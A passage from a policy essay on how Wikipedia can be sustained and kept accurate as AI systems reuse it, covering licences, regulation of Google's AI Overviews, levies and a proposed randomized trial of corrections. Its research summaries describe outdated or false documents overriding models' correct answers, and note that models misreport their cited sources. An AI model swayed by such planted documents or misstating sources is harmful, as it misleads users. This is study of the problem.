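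Whether the licence applies to training is disputed for similar reasons. Training involves copying the articles, but the law may already permit that copying, as fair use in the United States or as text and data mining in the European Union. If it does, the developer doesn't need the licence and its conditions don't apply.

Another dispute is whether a model trained on Wikipedia is itself an adaptation of it. If it were, a developer that published the model would have to release it under CC BY-SA, though one that kept the model on its own servers could still argue that it had shared only answers. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training material. The Munich case concerned song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised and the London case concerned an image generator, so neither settles the question for an encyclopedia.

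The Foundation asks for more than the licence clearly requires. It wants companies to link to the source, follow its branding guidelines, and respect the licence however they obtained the content. The best reason for the Foundation to have paying customers may be that a contract can make such requests binding, even for bare facts that copyright doesn't protect.

Links alone will not bring readers back in large numbers. According to figures from the internet company Cloudflare, cited by Tarkowski and Valdelli, Google crawled 2 pages for every visitor it sent to publishers in 2020, 6 in 2024 and 18 by mid-2025. But credit can still help accuracy, because the few readers who click can see on the talk page that editors disagree about a date, for example, and correct it themselves.

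When an AI answer credits Wikipedia with a link to the current article, the text may differ from the version the model used. Every version of a Wikipedia page has its own permanent address, so the answer could link to the exact version and show its date. Anyone could then check whether an error came from that version or from the model. The company should also confirm that the linked version contains the claim. A rule that merely rewards links to Wikipedia would encourage developers to add them to answers that came from somewhere else.

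Facts learned in pretraining are harder to credit because the model doesn't store their sources. The developer can instead publish the date and languages of the Wikipedia copy it used. Readers still couldn't trace a particular fact to its source, but editors would know which corrections were made too late for the model to have learned.

### Asking for something other than money

Creative Commons, the nonprofit that wrote the licence, proposed CC signals in June 2025. The idea is that whoever looks after a collection attaches a short statement, readable by people and programs, of what it expects from AI developers who use it. The first proposal had four options. All of them asked for credit, and three added a further condition:

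- a contribution to the collection itself, in money or in kind, in proportion to the developer's use and means;
- a contribution to the wider commons;
- or openness, so that the resulting AI system is open for others to use.

A signal lets a steward ask for something between unconditional use and refusal. New licence terms for Wikipedia would need permission from the thousands of editors who own its text, but the Foundation could add a signal without it, because a signal states a preference and doesn't change the licence. Like robots.txt, a signal relies on developers choosing to comply. Those that already ignore requests to keep out are unlikely to honour a request for a fair contribution unless customers, contracts or the law give them a reason to. Signals are most likely to influence companies that care about their reputation, which are also the most likely to sign a contract.

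In-kind contributions could do more for accuracy than a small payment. The Internet Archive already runs a bot that replaces dead links in Wikipedia's references with archived copies, so editors can check the claims. An AI company could cover the computing costs of a citation checker, such as Alaexis's script, for very little money.

AI companies could also report likely errors to Wikipedia's editors. Their systems constantly compare Wikipedia with other sources, and users tell chatbots when an answer is wrong. If an article gives a date as 1871 but a system finds three independent sources that give 1817, editors would want to know. At present, the company can fix its own answer and leave the article as it is, so the next company's model repeats the error.

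Editors would have to check the reports. Suppose a developer sends 10,000 a month and half are right, which is about the rate that Semnani and colleagues' program achieved for contradictions. At six minutes per report, editors would spend 1,000 hours a month, or 12 minutes for every real error. That would be worthwhile for one month, but editors could not keep it up permanently.

English Wikipedia had a similar experience with comments from human readers. In the early 2010s the Wikimedia Foundation tested a comment box on articles, but withdrew it after editors complained that picking out the useful comments took too much work.

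A workable scheme would therefore cap the error reports a developer sends at the number editors agree to handle, starting with the errors that the most users see. Each report should quote the sentence in the article and the conflicting passage in the source, with the source's date, so that editors can quickly reject reports that rely on circular sourcing. The developer should publish the share of its reports that editors confirmed and send fewer if that share is low. It should also pay for reviewers in languages with few editors. Reports should go to a public page, never straight into articles. Otherwise, someone could change an article by having a thousand accounts "correct" the chatbot.

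Developers could also report questions their systems could not answer from any good source. These reports would show editors where the data voids are before propagandists fill them. But a question about a little-known person may reveal who asked it. A company could publish only subjects that at least 1,000 different users had asked about, but that threshold would exclude the obscure biographies where Wikipedia most needs help. Error reports don't carry this privacy risk because they can consist entirely of published text.

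A small trial would be enough. A developer could take 1,000 error reports about one subject, send editors 500 chosen at random, and hold back the rest. After three months, the number of errors editors had fixed in each group, and how long the checking took, would show whether the reports were worth the editors' time.

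## Using law and public money to sustain the commons

An AI company can turn down such a trial. It can also keep its training data secret, and Google can put its own answer above every link to Wikipedia. Governments have four main ways to change what stewards can't change by agreement:

| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | How it could make answers truer |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data disclosure | In force in the EU, with a looser law in California | Editors could see which copy of Wikipedia a model learned from |
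| Competition law | In force against Google in the UK; investigations in the EU and Turkey | Sites could withhold faulty pages, and users could check sources |
| Levies on AI services | Proposed | Money for reviewing and for the sources editors cite |
| Public funding | Pays for some national models | Open training data, and steady support for checking |

### What a training-data summary reveals

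The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

Under the Commission's template, developers report the amount of training text only in very broad bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Olmo 3's mix of 6.4 trillion tokens and one a thousandth that size. Developers must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, and can describe smaller ones in general terms. For sites they crawled themselves, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

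Wikipedia made up 0.04% of Olmo 3's mix, far below the threshold, so a developer that downloaded the same text as a separate file would not have to name it. A developer that crawled wikipedia.org would almost certainly have to list the site, but would not have to say how much text came from it. Whether the summary names Wikipedia therefore depends on how the developer fetched the articles, even though the method makes no difference to what the model learned.

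The makers of Apertus, a Swiss public model, and SmolLM3, from Hugging Face, have published summaries of their training data, but both had already described it in detail. California has required developers to post a high-level summary since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with short descriptions of broad categories, such as public web data. These descriptions don't show how many times a model was trained on Wikipedia, or whether its copy still gave the chemist's birth year as 1871.

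A better template would require developers to disclose the date, languages and number of training passes for any reference work that volunteers maintain, whatever its share of the training mix. Developers can reasonably object that their exact mix is a trade secret, but the date of a Wikipedia dump hardly is, since every competitor can download the same file. Disclosure would let editors and researchers see which corrections a model can't have learned, though it wouldn't correct any answers itself.

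### Refusing AI summaries without leaving search

In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google alone. On 3 June 2026 it used this power to impose the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its AI features and from AI training, and must not rank or display those pages differently in ordinary search results because the publisher has opted out. "Publisher" here means anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rule covers Wikipedia as well as newspapers.

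The British rule applies to answers shown to users in the UK, but Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reports that Google would offer the controls worldwide. A site can therefore refuse AI summaries and stay in search, but it may gain little, because Google can still show a summary of other sites above the links. In an essay on their experiment, Agarwal and Sen note that links inside AI Overviews received only about 8% of all clicks, so a site is unlikely to get many visitors from a search with an overview whether or not it opts out. They suggest redesigning the results page, since overviews at the very top caused most of the lost clicks.

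Opting out does even less for Wikipedia than for a newspaper. The CMA allows Google to keep using open-source datasets, even if they contain pages whose publishers have opted out, and Wikipedia's entire text is available as an open dataset. Many publishers called this a loophole. The CMA replied that its rule concerns what Google collects by crawling, and that open datasets are available to everyone. Google also doesn't have to remove text it has already added to its models.

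Controls for single pages, which Google said would take nine months to introduce, look more useful for accuracy. The Foundation could withhold an article while someone was attacking it, or all the translations that Korean editors had not yet reviewed, and leave the rest available. This would work only if Google acted quickly. A control that took three weeks to take effect would not have helped with the 17-day rewrite of Amish Shah's article. The CMA requires the controls to be "effective and efficient", but Google argued that requiring fast-acting or automatable controls would be disproportionate.

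Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach them. It has to tell publishers how often its AI features show their pages and how often users click. These figures would give the Foundation much better evidence of lost readers than a comparison of language editions. However, Google can combine the figures for all its AI features into one total.

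The CMA dropped the part of its proposal most directly concerned with truth, a requirement that Google disclose measurements of how factual its AI answers are. The final version only requires Google to explain what it does to ensure and measure factuality. The CMA reasoned that AI answers are probabilistic and can't always be right, that requiring figures from Google alone would put the company at a disadvantage, and that the CMA had seen no evidence of Google doing worse than comparable services.

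The first reason is weak, because an error rate is the natural way to describe a system that is sometimes wrong. The second is better, since users can't compare Google's error rate with those of rivals that don't publish theirs. But it is a reason to make every large provider publish its error rate, which would take a broader law.

The CMA also rejected a special complaints process for sites that Google misquotes, because Google's index covers several billion websites. An editor who finds a false date attributed to Wikipedia in an overview can press the "thumbs down" button. The Foundation could withdraw the page, but that would remove the correct version along with the misquotation.

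### The cases in Brussels and Ankara

The European Commission has been investigating the same conduct since 9 December 2025 (Sinico, 2025, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*). According to Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices*, the Commission was concerned that Google used publishers' content without appropriate compensation, and that publishers couldn't refuse this use without losing access to Google Search.

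Google's worldwide opt-out may have answered the second concern, at least in theory. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they planned to use it and what would persuade them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publishing groups complained to the Commission on 29 October, three months after AI Overviews reached France. Their public statement contains no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission's investigation could end in binding changes or in fines of up to 10% of Google's global revenue. A separate EU decision against Google Search, with a fine of €460 million, did not cover AI Overviews.

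Turkey has moved faster but less precisely. On 8 October, its competition board adopted an interim order that lets news publishers refuse AI use of their content without losing visibility elsewhere on Google. The order also requires terms that reflect the content's economic value. The announcement sets no deadline and no technical method (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*).

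Payment is becoming the main demand. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a French press association has asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews. The CMA may consider further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value". Such payments would help Wikipedia mostly by supporting the newspapers it cites. Wikipedia can't bargain as a newspaper can by refusing permission, because its licence already gives permission to everyone.

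### A levy on AI services

A levy doesn't depend on a rightsholder's power to refuse use, so it could also pay for works that are free to use. The best-known proposal comes from Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank. *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025) treats the survival of public knowledge as a problem separate from creators' copyright claims. Keller's follow-up essay in Bot Populi, *Who pays for the commons*, describes a levy on commercial AI services that would fund information producers, custodians and public institutions.

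The charge would fall on the sale of AI services, not on the copying of works for training. This matters for an encyclopedia, because copyright doesn't cover the facts that models take from it. A country could also tax a service its residents use even if the developer trained the model elsewhere.

Other proposals give more weight to creators' rights. Open Future's *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright* proposes a levy on part of the surplus from training and a right for individual creators to opt out. The University of Southampton's *UoS Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* proposes a compulsory licence for the UK, along with a trust, training-data disclosure and audits. The brief aims to sustain the creative industries, so volunteers would have to make sure that the trust's rules covered them too.

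The income for Wikipedia would depend on four numbers:

payment = taxed revenue × levy rate × (1 − running costs) × Wikipedia's share

Suppose AI services earn $100 billion a year, a round figure chosen for the arithmetic, and a fifth of that comes from the countries that adopt the levy. Assume a rate of 1%, running costs of 10% of the proceeds, and a 5% share for Wikipedia and its sister projects:

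| | A fifth of the market | The whole market |
|---|---|---|
| Taxed revenue | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Fund after running costs | $180 million | $900 million |
| Payment to the Foundation | $9 million | $45 million |
| Compared with its revenue of $209 million | 4% | 22% |

The smaller payment is about what Wikimedia Enterprise earns. If companies cancelled their Enterprise contracts in response to the levy, the Foundation would gain almost nothing and could no longer make them credit Wikipedia or update their copies. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting companies deduct their existing contributions from the levy, up to a limit.

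Deciding who gets the money is harder than collecting it. Large publishers and collecting societies have lawyers and member lists, but the volunteers who patrol Wikipedia don't. Paying by page count would reward mass production, and paying by AI citations would favour subjects that are already popular. A fund for accuracy would do better to pay for specific work, such as digitising local newspapers or checking translations, and it should publish every grant.

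A levy on revenue places a fairly light burden on small developers. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to tax, and the law could exempt the first $50 million of a company's revenue. Reporting duties may cost a small company more than the levy, so the exemption should cover those too.

Money could also discourage volunteers. In well-known psychology experiments, people who were paid to work on a puzzle they enjoyed spent less time on it once the payment stopped. Wikipedia's editors may also ask why they should check articles for free when someone else gets $20 an hour. This is a good reason to spend the money on things editors can't easily supply themselves, such as library access, archived sources and reviewers for languages that have almost no editors. A levy can also do only so much for the large editions, because they are short of people more than money, and funding can't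 make people interested in a subject.

### Publicly funded models and the plan for 2030

In 2025 the UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance recognised Wikipedia as a digital public good, a label for open projects that serve the UN's development goals. The label gives officials who want to fund Wikipedia a recognised category for it, but brings no money or legal protection.

Governments have been more willing to pay for models. The Swiss Confederation funded Apertus, a fully open, multilingual model built by two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre. Despite its public funding, Apertus can learn the wrong year, 1871, from an article as easily as a commercial model can. But because its training data are open, researchers can look for the sentence containing the error, remove it and train a new version.

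Tarkowski and Valdelli want the Wikimedia movement to help build such systems. Their July 2026 white paper, for Open Future and Wikimedia CH, compares three stances:

- *Defensive closure* restricts access, through blocking or exclusive licensing deals.
- *Passive acceptance* keeps everything open and leaves the terms of reuse to others.
- *An active stance* bargains over credit, transparency and contributions, and supports AI systems whose makers share the aims of the commons.

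They argue that closure and passive openness fail in similar ways. Closure protects the commons by making it less useful, and passive openness lets companies take value from it without giving any back. They concede that passive openness worked for about two decades, when reuse still brought readers and contributors back to the commons.

Tarkowski and Valdelli want Wikimedia and its partners to build and govern AI interfaces through which, by 2030, people read and produce free knowledge. This would make the movement "one of the primary user-facing knowledge interfaces", and the interfaces would send readers back to Wikipedia. They don't propose a Wikimedia version of ChatGPT, and they accept that no Wikimedia organisation could afford to build a leading model alone. They suggest seed money from the Wikimedia Endowment, shared funding from several partners, and a push for new rules at the 2027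 AI summit in Geneva.

Tarkowski and Valdelli say a good mission should be measurable, but their plan sets no targets for users, cost or accuracy, where numbers matter most. Three years is also very little time to build a popular service when competitors already have hundreds of millions of users. Few people would choose the public model because of how it was governed if its answers were noticeably worse.

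A smaller part of the programme could help much sooner. Tarkowski and Valdelli call for machine-readable signals of an article's editorial state. These could show, for example, that nobody has reviewed a translation, or that editors are disputing the chemist's birth year. Any model could then warn the user or look for another source. Governments could pay for these signals without waiting for a public chatbot, and commercial developers could use them too.

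### The case for leaving openness alone

Many supporters of free knowledge would reject much of this, because Wikipedia exists to spread knowledge and a chatbot that tells a million people the right date does that. Tarkowski and Valdelli themselves write that the use of Wikipedia in AI models should count as a success by the original logic of free knowledge.

New restrictions would also burden small users more than large companies. The largest companies already have copies of the text, and they can pay for licences and lawyers. A graduate student who wants to measure how often models repeat Wikipedia's errors has neither the copies nor the money. If each reuse needed a contract, the student might drop the project while the companies carried on, and the public would know less about whether models are truthful. Emergency limits on crawlers have already affected a mirror of Wikidata and small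 tools.

Creative Commons' *How to keep the internet human* (2026) replies that a commons has always needed shared rules for reuse, and that without them people are losing the instinct to share. The Stack Overflow figures make that worry plausible, though a simpler explanation is that programmers stopped posting there because a chatbot answered them faster. Tarkowski and Valdelli also cite a survey of 43 heritage institutions, 27 of which blamed AI training bots for recent surges in traffic. If bot traffic crashes a small museum's server, the museum can't leave its collection open.

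Defenders of openness are right that the text should stay open, but they are less convincing about the labour and servers that sustain it. Remedies should therefore not require new permissions to read or copy. Disclosure duties and a levy on large commercial services meet that condition. A general licensing requirement for training would not, and it would do the most damage to the open models whose data researchers can inspect.

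### Paying for a reference work without deciding what it says

A government that funds an encyclopedia can threaten to withdraw the money. In 2025 the US Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting, after Republicans accused the broadcasters of bias. Congress made the threat clear to everyone who relied on the money without having to censor a programme.

Germany gives its politicians less control over its broadcasters' budgets. Households pay a fee, an independent commission works out how much the broadcasters need, and the state parliaments approve the amount. When one state blocked an increase in 2020, the Constitutional Court put it into effect the next year. State governments later held back another increase, so even this arrangement still depends partly on political goodwill.

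Wikipedia has an advantage over a broadcaster because its host, the Wikimedia Foundation, doesn't write the articles. A government could fund the servers, archives and reviewing tools without having a say over any sentence. The funding contract should bar officials from asking for changes through the Foundation, and the Foundation should publish any such request. The Foundation could also cap funding from any one government at, say, 5% of its revenue, or about $10 million a year, which it could lose without closing anything essential. The white paper's rule that no single funder should have sole influence is similar, but a numerical cap is easier to enforce.

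Money for sources needs more care, because editors can cite only what they can find. A ministry that digitised the state newspaper but not the opposition's would bias thousands of articles without editing any of them. Librarians or historians should choose which collections to digitise, using published criteria. Grants for reviewing could follow a formula, such as the number of speakers per active editor in each language, which would direct money to editions with few people checking them. Matching readers' small donations would leave the choice to the public, but it would favour languages whose speakers have money to give.

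An endowment gives the strongest protection, since a government that has handed over the capital can't easily take it back. If the Wikimedia Endowment received $100 million and spent 4% of it a year, the $4 million would pay for 200,000 hours of checking annually at $20 an hour.

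## Testing whether a policy makes models more truthful

An endowment that pays for 200,000 hours of checking a year would probably make Wikipedia more accurate. It would make chatbots more accurate only if the corrections reach them and appear in their answers. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that follows corrections from an article to a chatbot's answer, but researchers have tested parts of this process, mostly with altered copies of documents.

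### Answers from rewritten articles

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, simulated what happens when language models rewrite a reference work. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,857 multiple-choice questions about articles from Wikinews, Wikipedia's sister site for news, and then had several models revise every article. For each question, a search program gave the answering model the three passages that seemed closest to the question. In another version, the model got the whole article.

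Pooling the yearly results gives these shares of correct answers for GPT-4o-mini, which got 75% right without any documents:

| Text of the articles | Three retrieved passages | Whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 96% |
| Revised by GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 96% |
| Revised by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 88% |
| Revised by Gemini 3 | 84% | 93% |

The losses came from details that the revisions dropped or blurred; nobody planted errors in these articles. One original article gave 11 March 2021 as the day the International Space Station released a pallet of old batteries. The revision had only "March 2021", and the answering model chose 8 March.

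In one case, poor retrieval lowered accuracy more than rewriting did. DeepSeek-V3, which had probably learned much of the news in training, got 86% right with no documents but only 77% with passages from the original articles. With the whole article, it got about 97%.

The simulation shows that careless rewriting can remove facts that a model needs, but it is weak evidence of how much harm this does today. The researchers revised every article, whereas they estimate from word frequencies that language models have affected about 1% of the text in some Wikipedia categories. If accuracy fell by 5 points on 1% of articles, the average would fall by 0.05 points, too little for an ordinary test to detect. The damage could still be serious for subjects whose only article has been rewritten.

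Huang and colleagues also tested Flores, a translation benchmark made up of Wikipedia sentences and reference translations. When they replaced the references in 11 languages with translations by GPT-4o-mini, most scores rose, apparently because machine translations resemble one another more than they resemble human ones. For French, Meta's NLLB had scored slightly below a rival from Helsinki on a measure of word overlap (87.0 against 88.4), but it scored well above it with the machine-written references (96.8 against 89.4).

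That is a good reason to keep machine-written text out of answer keys. But professional translators wrote the real Flores references, so contamination of Wikipedia would not change them. The experiment applies to a future benchmark whose makers copy translations from the web without checking who wrote them.

### How quickly a correction spreads

On 12 August 2026 somebody changed Sam Altman's English Wikipedia biography to say, falsely, that he had died. A volunteer undid the edit 41 minutes later, but by then Google had copied the false death date into its information panel. The blogger onyxdigital points out in *The correction runs on a different clock* that Wikipedia's public history gives the exact time of the correction, while Google publishes no such record for its panel. The blogger found no evidence that a language model repeated the claim.

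Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, asked seven AI services the same 11 questions around the 2026 Winter Olympics. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity reflected the news in their answers within 24 hours, while Claude and Meta AI kept describing the athletes as they had been before the events. This is weak evidence about how quickly AI services reflect encyclopedia corrections, because a famous skier's crash produces thousands of new pages, while a corrected birth year may change only one.

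Publishing a correction doesn't always stop chatbots from repeating a false claim, even for news. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles on those claims, and got misinformation both times.

The best recent measurements are in *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), which uses 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, such as footballers' clubs and drug labels. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23% of the open questions correctly. When it used its own web search, 93.5% of the answers it gave were correct. Search therefore lets the model find most changes of this kind, although many of them were well publicised.

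The remaining failures often occurred when a model searched but didn't open a page. When asked in August whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Across seven model set-ups, answers based only on the short extracts in search results were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

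The longest delay may occur before anyone corrects the source. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports on 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers. For citations added before the retraction, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years. Until the article is corrected, an AI company gains nothing by updating its index every 15 minutes.

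*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), the study behind that report, warns that even when a Wikipedia article notes a retraction, models may learn the retracted finding and ignore the notice. For *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Thelwall asked three models without web access about 161 prominent retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, they wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted.

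### When a document contradicts what the model learned

A corrected article helps only if the model follows it over the outdated information it learned in training. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this with 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. Four open models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials, which is encouraging for anyone who corrects articles.

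The models also followed outdated documents far too often. Even without an instruction to trust it, one outdated document changed 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Newer models are vulnerable too. In a stress test on medical questions, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers.

Giving the date helped little. But when the text stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 test cases. This supports attaching machine-readable warnings to articles, as long as they state which claim is out of date and since when.

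In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) wrote false encyclopedia-style documents about psychology, economics and health. They used only questions that all five of their models could already answer reliably. The models still adopted the documents' false answers most of the time. Only about a third of responses in the wider test flagged any conflict, but models that flagged one were much more likely to keep the right answer.

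Models are less likely to accept implausible claims. The models Luo and colleagues tested mostly resisted the plainly absurd claims in an older test set. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that models followed less plausible passages less often, and did worse when a task required them to contradict what they had learned. A wrong birth year is highly plausible, so models will probably accept it, and its correction just as easily.

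Real searches return several documents that disagree. *HoH* (2025), a test of outdated information, found that search systems returned outdated material more than half the time. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave GPT-5.4-mini documents that contained the right answers to 144 questions, then mixed in misleading ones:

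| Misleading documents | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages about a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same, plus invented claims and old pages with new dates | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Correcting one article while ten copies still carry the error may therefore achieve little. Hu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of true and false documents, so the model relied heavily on where a claim came from. If it gives more weight to Wikipedia's address, a correction there could outweigh several uncorrected copies, but an error there could also outweigh several accurate ones.

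### A precedent from chemistry

Researchers have randomised Wikipedia's content before to study its effect on the outside world. In *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) had doctoral students write 43 articles on advanced chemistry topics missing from the encyclopedia. The researchers uploaded a random half in January 2015 and held back the rest until the experiment was over. They compared the wording of both sets with that of new papers in chemistry journals.

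The wording of papers moved closer to the published Wikipedia articles than to the unpublished ones. Thompson and Hanley estimate that a Wikipedia article changed about one in 300 meaningful words in related papers. The unpublished articles let them measure how the language of chemistry was changing anyway, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed.

Wikipedia's editors rejected some of the new articles and merged others into existing pages. Thompson and Hanley kept all of these articles in their randomly assigned group, because dropping the rejected ones would have left a better-written group to compare with the unpublished half. They ran a second experiment with 45 econometrics articles, but those pages had less than a thirtieth of the first experiment's readers, and it was too small to detect an effect.

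### A trial of corrections

The same method would work for errors. A team of researchers and Wikipedia editors could proceed as follows:

1. *Collect known errors.* Each should have one clear answer in a primary source, such as a birth register or a court judgment. Semnani and colleagues' program for finding contradictions is a good start, since people confirmed about half its flags. The team should correct anything harmful immediately and leave it out of the trial, including errors about living people, medicine and current elections.
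2. *Fix the plan in advance.* The team asks the editing community for consent and registers its main result, such as the share of correct answers with search after 27 days. It can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of errors, which lets anyone check later that the list hasn't changed without revealing its contents.
3. *Divide the errors at random.* It helps to pair errors with similar page views, languages and numbers of copies elsewhere, then toss a coin within each pair.
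4. *Ask the questions before changing anything.* "In what year was she born?" is neutral, but "Was she born in 1871?" suggests an answer. The team puts each question to several models, with search and without, in fresh sessions with no stored history.
5. *Correct one half on the same day* and the other half four weeks later. Each correction cites the primary source, as any good edit would.
6. *Repeat the questions* after 1, 7, 14 and 27 days, and save the answers, the model versions and the pages that each model opened.
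7. *Grade the answers without knowing the group.* Two people compare them with the primary source and record whether each is right, repeats the old error, gives another wrong value or declines to answer.

The questions asked without search are a check. A model that finished training before the trial can't have learned the corrections, so its answers should differ between the groups only by chance. A larger difference would suggest that the groups were unequal from the start or that the service was searching anyway.

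The graders must not use Wikipedia as their answer key, or a model that repeats a Wikipedia error would score well until the error is corrected and badly afterward. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compares old answer keys with current facts, which it looks up in Wikipedia first. That is reasonable for well-known recent events but unsuitable here. Answers taken from primary sources also need a final check because they can become outdated. Hu and colleagues found that most of the wrong answer keys in their test had once been right.

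A language model could sort the easy answers, but people should grade a large sample. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines how model graders fail when the official answer conflicts with what they learned. A grader trained on the old article might mark 1871 as correct. Some of the questions should also allow an ordinary reply, because Walters and colleagues found that requiring a fixed answer line reduced one model's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points.

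### How many errors the trial needs

Suppose models answer half the questions correctly while the articles are wrong, and the team wants to detect a rise to 70%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of errors in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the answers vary randomly, and the last term is the effect size squared.

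So about 180 errors would be enough in ideal conditions. Asking five models about each error three times produces 2,700 answers, but these are not independent results because they concern the same 180 errors. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 50% to 60%, takes many more errors, about 385 per group.

Other editors will keep changing Wikipedia during the trial. If they correct a quarter of the waiting errors early and undo a tenth of the trial's corrections, the expected results become 55% and 68%. Detecting that difference takes about 216 errors per group, so I would aim for 220, or 440 in all.

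Starting from known errors also keeps the trial affordable. Suppose a foundation instead randomised whole articles to extra reviewing and asked models about claims chosen at random. If 3% of claims are wrong, reviewers fix half of them, and each fix raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points, accuracy rises by only 0.3 points. If models start at 90% accuracy, detecting that gain would take about 155,000 claims in each group. It is much cheaper to count the errors a policy fixes and use the trial's result to estimate how many of those fixes change models' answers.

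### Why the trial must never plant errors

Adding false dates would give the researchers more control over the experiment, because they could choose where and when each error appeared. It would also mislead readers, waste volunteers' time and spread false claims to places where the researchers couldn't remove them. The false report of Altman's death spread to Google within 41 minutes. In 2005, a false story about the journalist John Seigenthaler stayed on two other sites for three weeks after Wikipedia had removed it.

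It is also risky to post unreliable material on Wikipedia in the hope that editors will improve it. Reeves and Simperl found seven studies that posted machine-generated content on the live site to see what editors did with it, and they note that such content may never be edited.

Leaving a known error in place for four weeks also raises an ethical concern, which is why harmful errors don't belong in the trial. But the researchers did not create the errors, many of which would have stood for years without the project, and the team can't correct 440 articles at once anyway. Any editor remains free to fix an error early.

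Researchers who need false documents can put them directly into the model's prompt, as Luo and colleagues did, so that Wikipedia's readers never see them. A four-week delay is too short for studying the effect on training, because both halves of the trial will be correct by the time most developers download their next copy of Wikipedia. Researchers could instead train two copies of a small open model on the same text, correcting the errors in the text for only one of them.

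*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) came close to this. It tested passages added by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that includes one of the paper's authors. It compared a small model trained further on those passages with one trained further on random Wikipedia text. The first model made better predictions about animal welfare, but the random text was about other subjects, so the result may show only that a model learns a topic by reading about it. A test using two copies of the same text, one with 1817 and the other with 1871, would avoid that problem.

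### Measures that can improve while answers don't

Most policies will never get their own trial, so the people who run them will need routine measures:

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of claims a reviewer can verify | It rises if editors delete true claims that are hard to check, and a verified source can still be wrong |
| Time to correction | It leaves out errors that nobody has found |
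| Age of the copy a model uses | A newer copy can contain fresh vandalism, and a model may not use it |
| Accuracy on rare topics | A model can raise it by declining the hardest questions |
| Accuracy in small languages | Translated English questions may test subjects that the language's readers rarely ask about |

Time to correction is the easiest measure to misread. If an edition's editors fix 90 acts of vandalism within five minutes and ten wrong dates after eight years, the median is at most five minutes, even though the wrong dates probably reached far more training sets. Reporting obvious vandalism separately from plausible errors would solve most of this problem.

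Accuracy should be reported with the number of refusals, because a model can raise its accuracy by answering fewer questions. A model that answers 50 questions out of 100 and gets 45 right is 90% accurate on the questions it answers. Another that answers all 100 and gets 70 right is less accurate, but it gives 25 more correct answers and 25 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on its purpose.

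Tests in small languages need fluent graders and questions from local sources. Hu and colleagues' 144 questions are all in English, so we can't tell from their results whether a correction in Kannada reaches people who ask in Kannada.

### When the article is right and the answer is wrong

After an editor corrects the chemist's birth year, a chatbot may still answer 1871 because it didn't search, retrieved an old extract or found a site that had copied the error. It may also have learned both years. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies this last case by training models on pairs of invented biographies that differ in one detail, then tracing how the two versions compete when the model completes a sentence.

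Sometimes the model has the corrected page and still gives the old answer. Walters and colleagues gave three open models a footballer's current Wikipedia page and a list of facts that named his old club. They then checked which club the model favoured at each layer, or successive step, of its calculation. When the answer was wrong, two of the models had favoured the new club in some later layers, but the old one overtook it just before the answer. Because the prompt also named the old club, the test doesn't show how strongly the model's memory alone would affect the answer.

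Better sources don't stop a model from misreporting them. In 27 of the 33 cases where Walters and colleagues asked for a source and got an outdated answer, the answer contradicted the cited page, which had the correct information.

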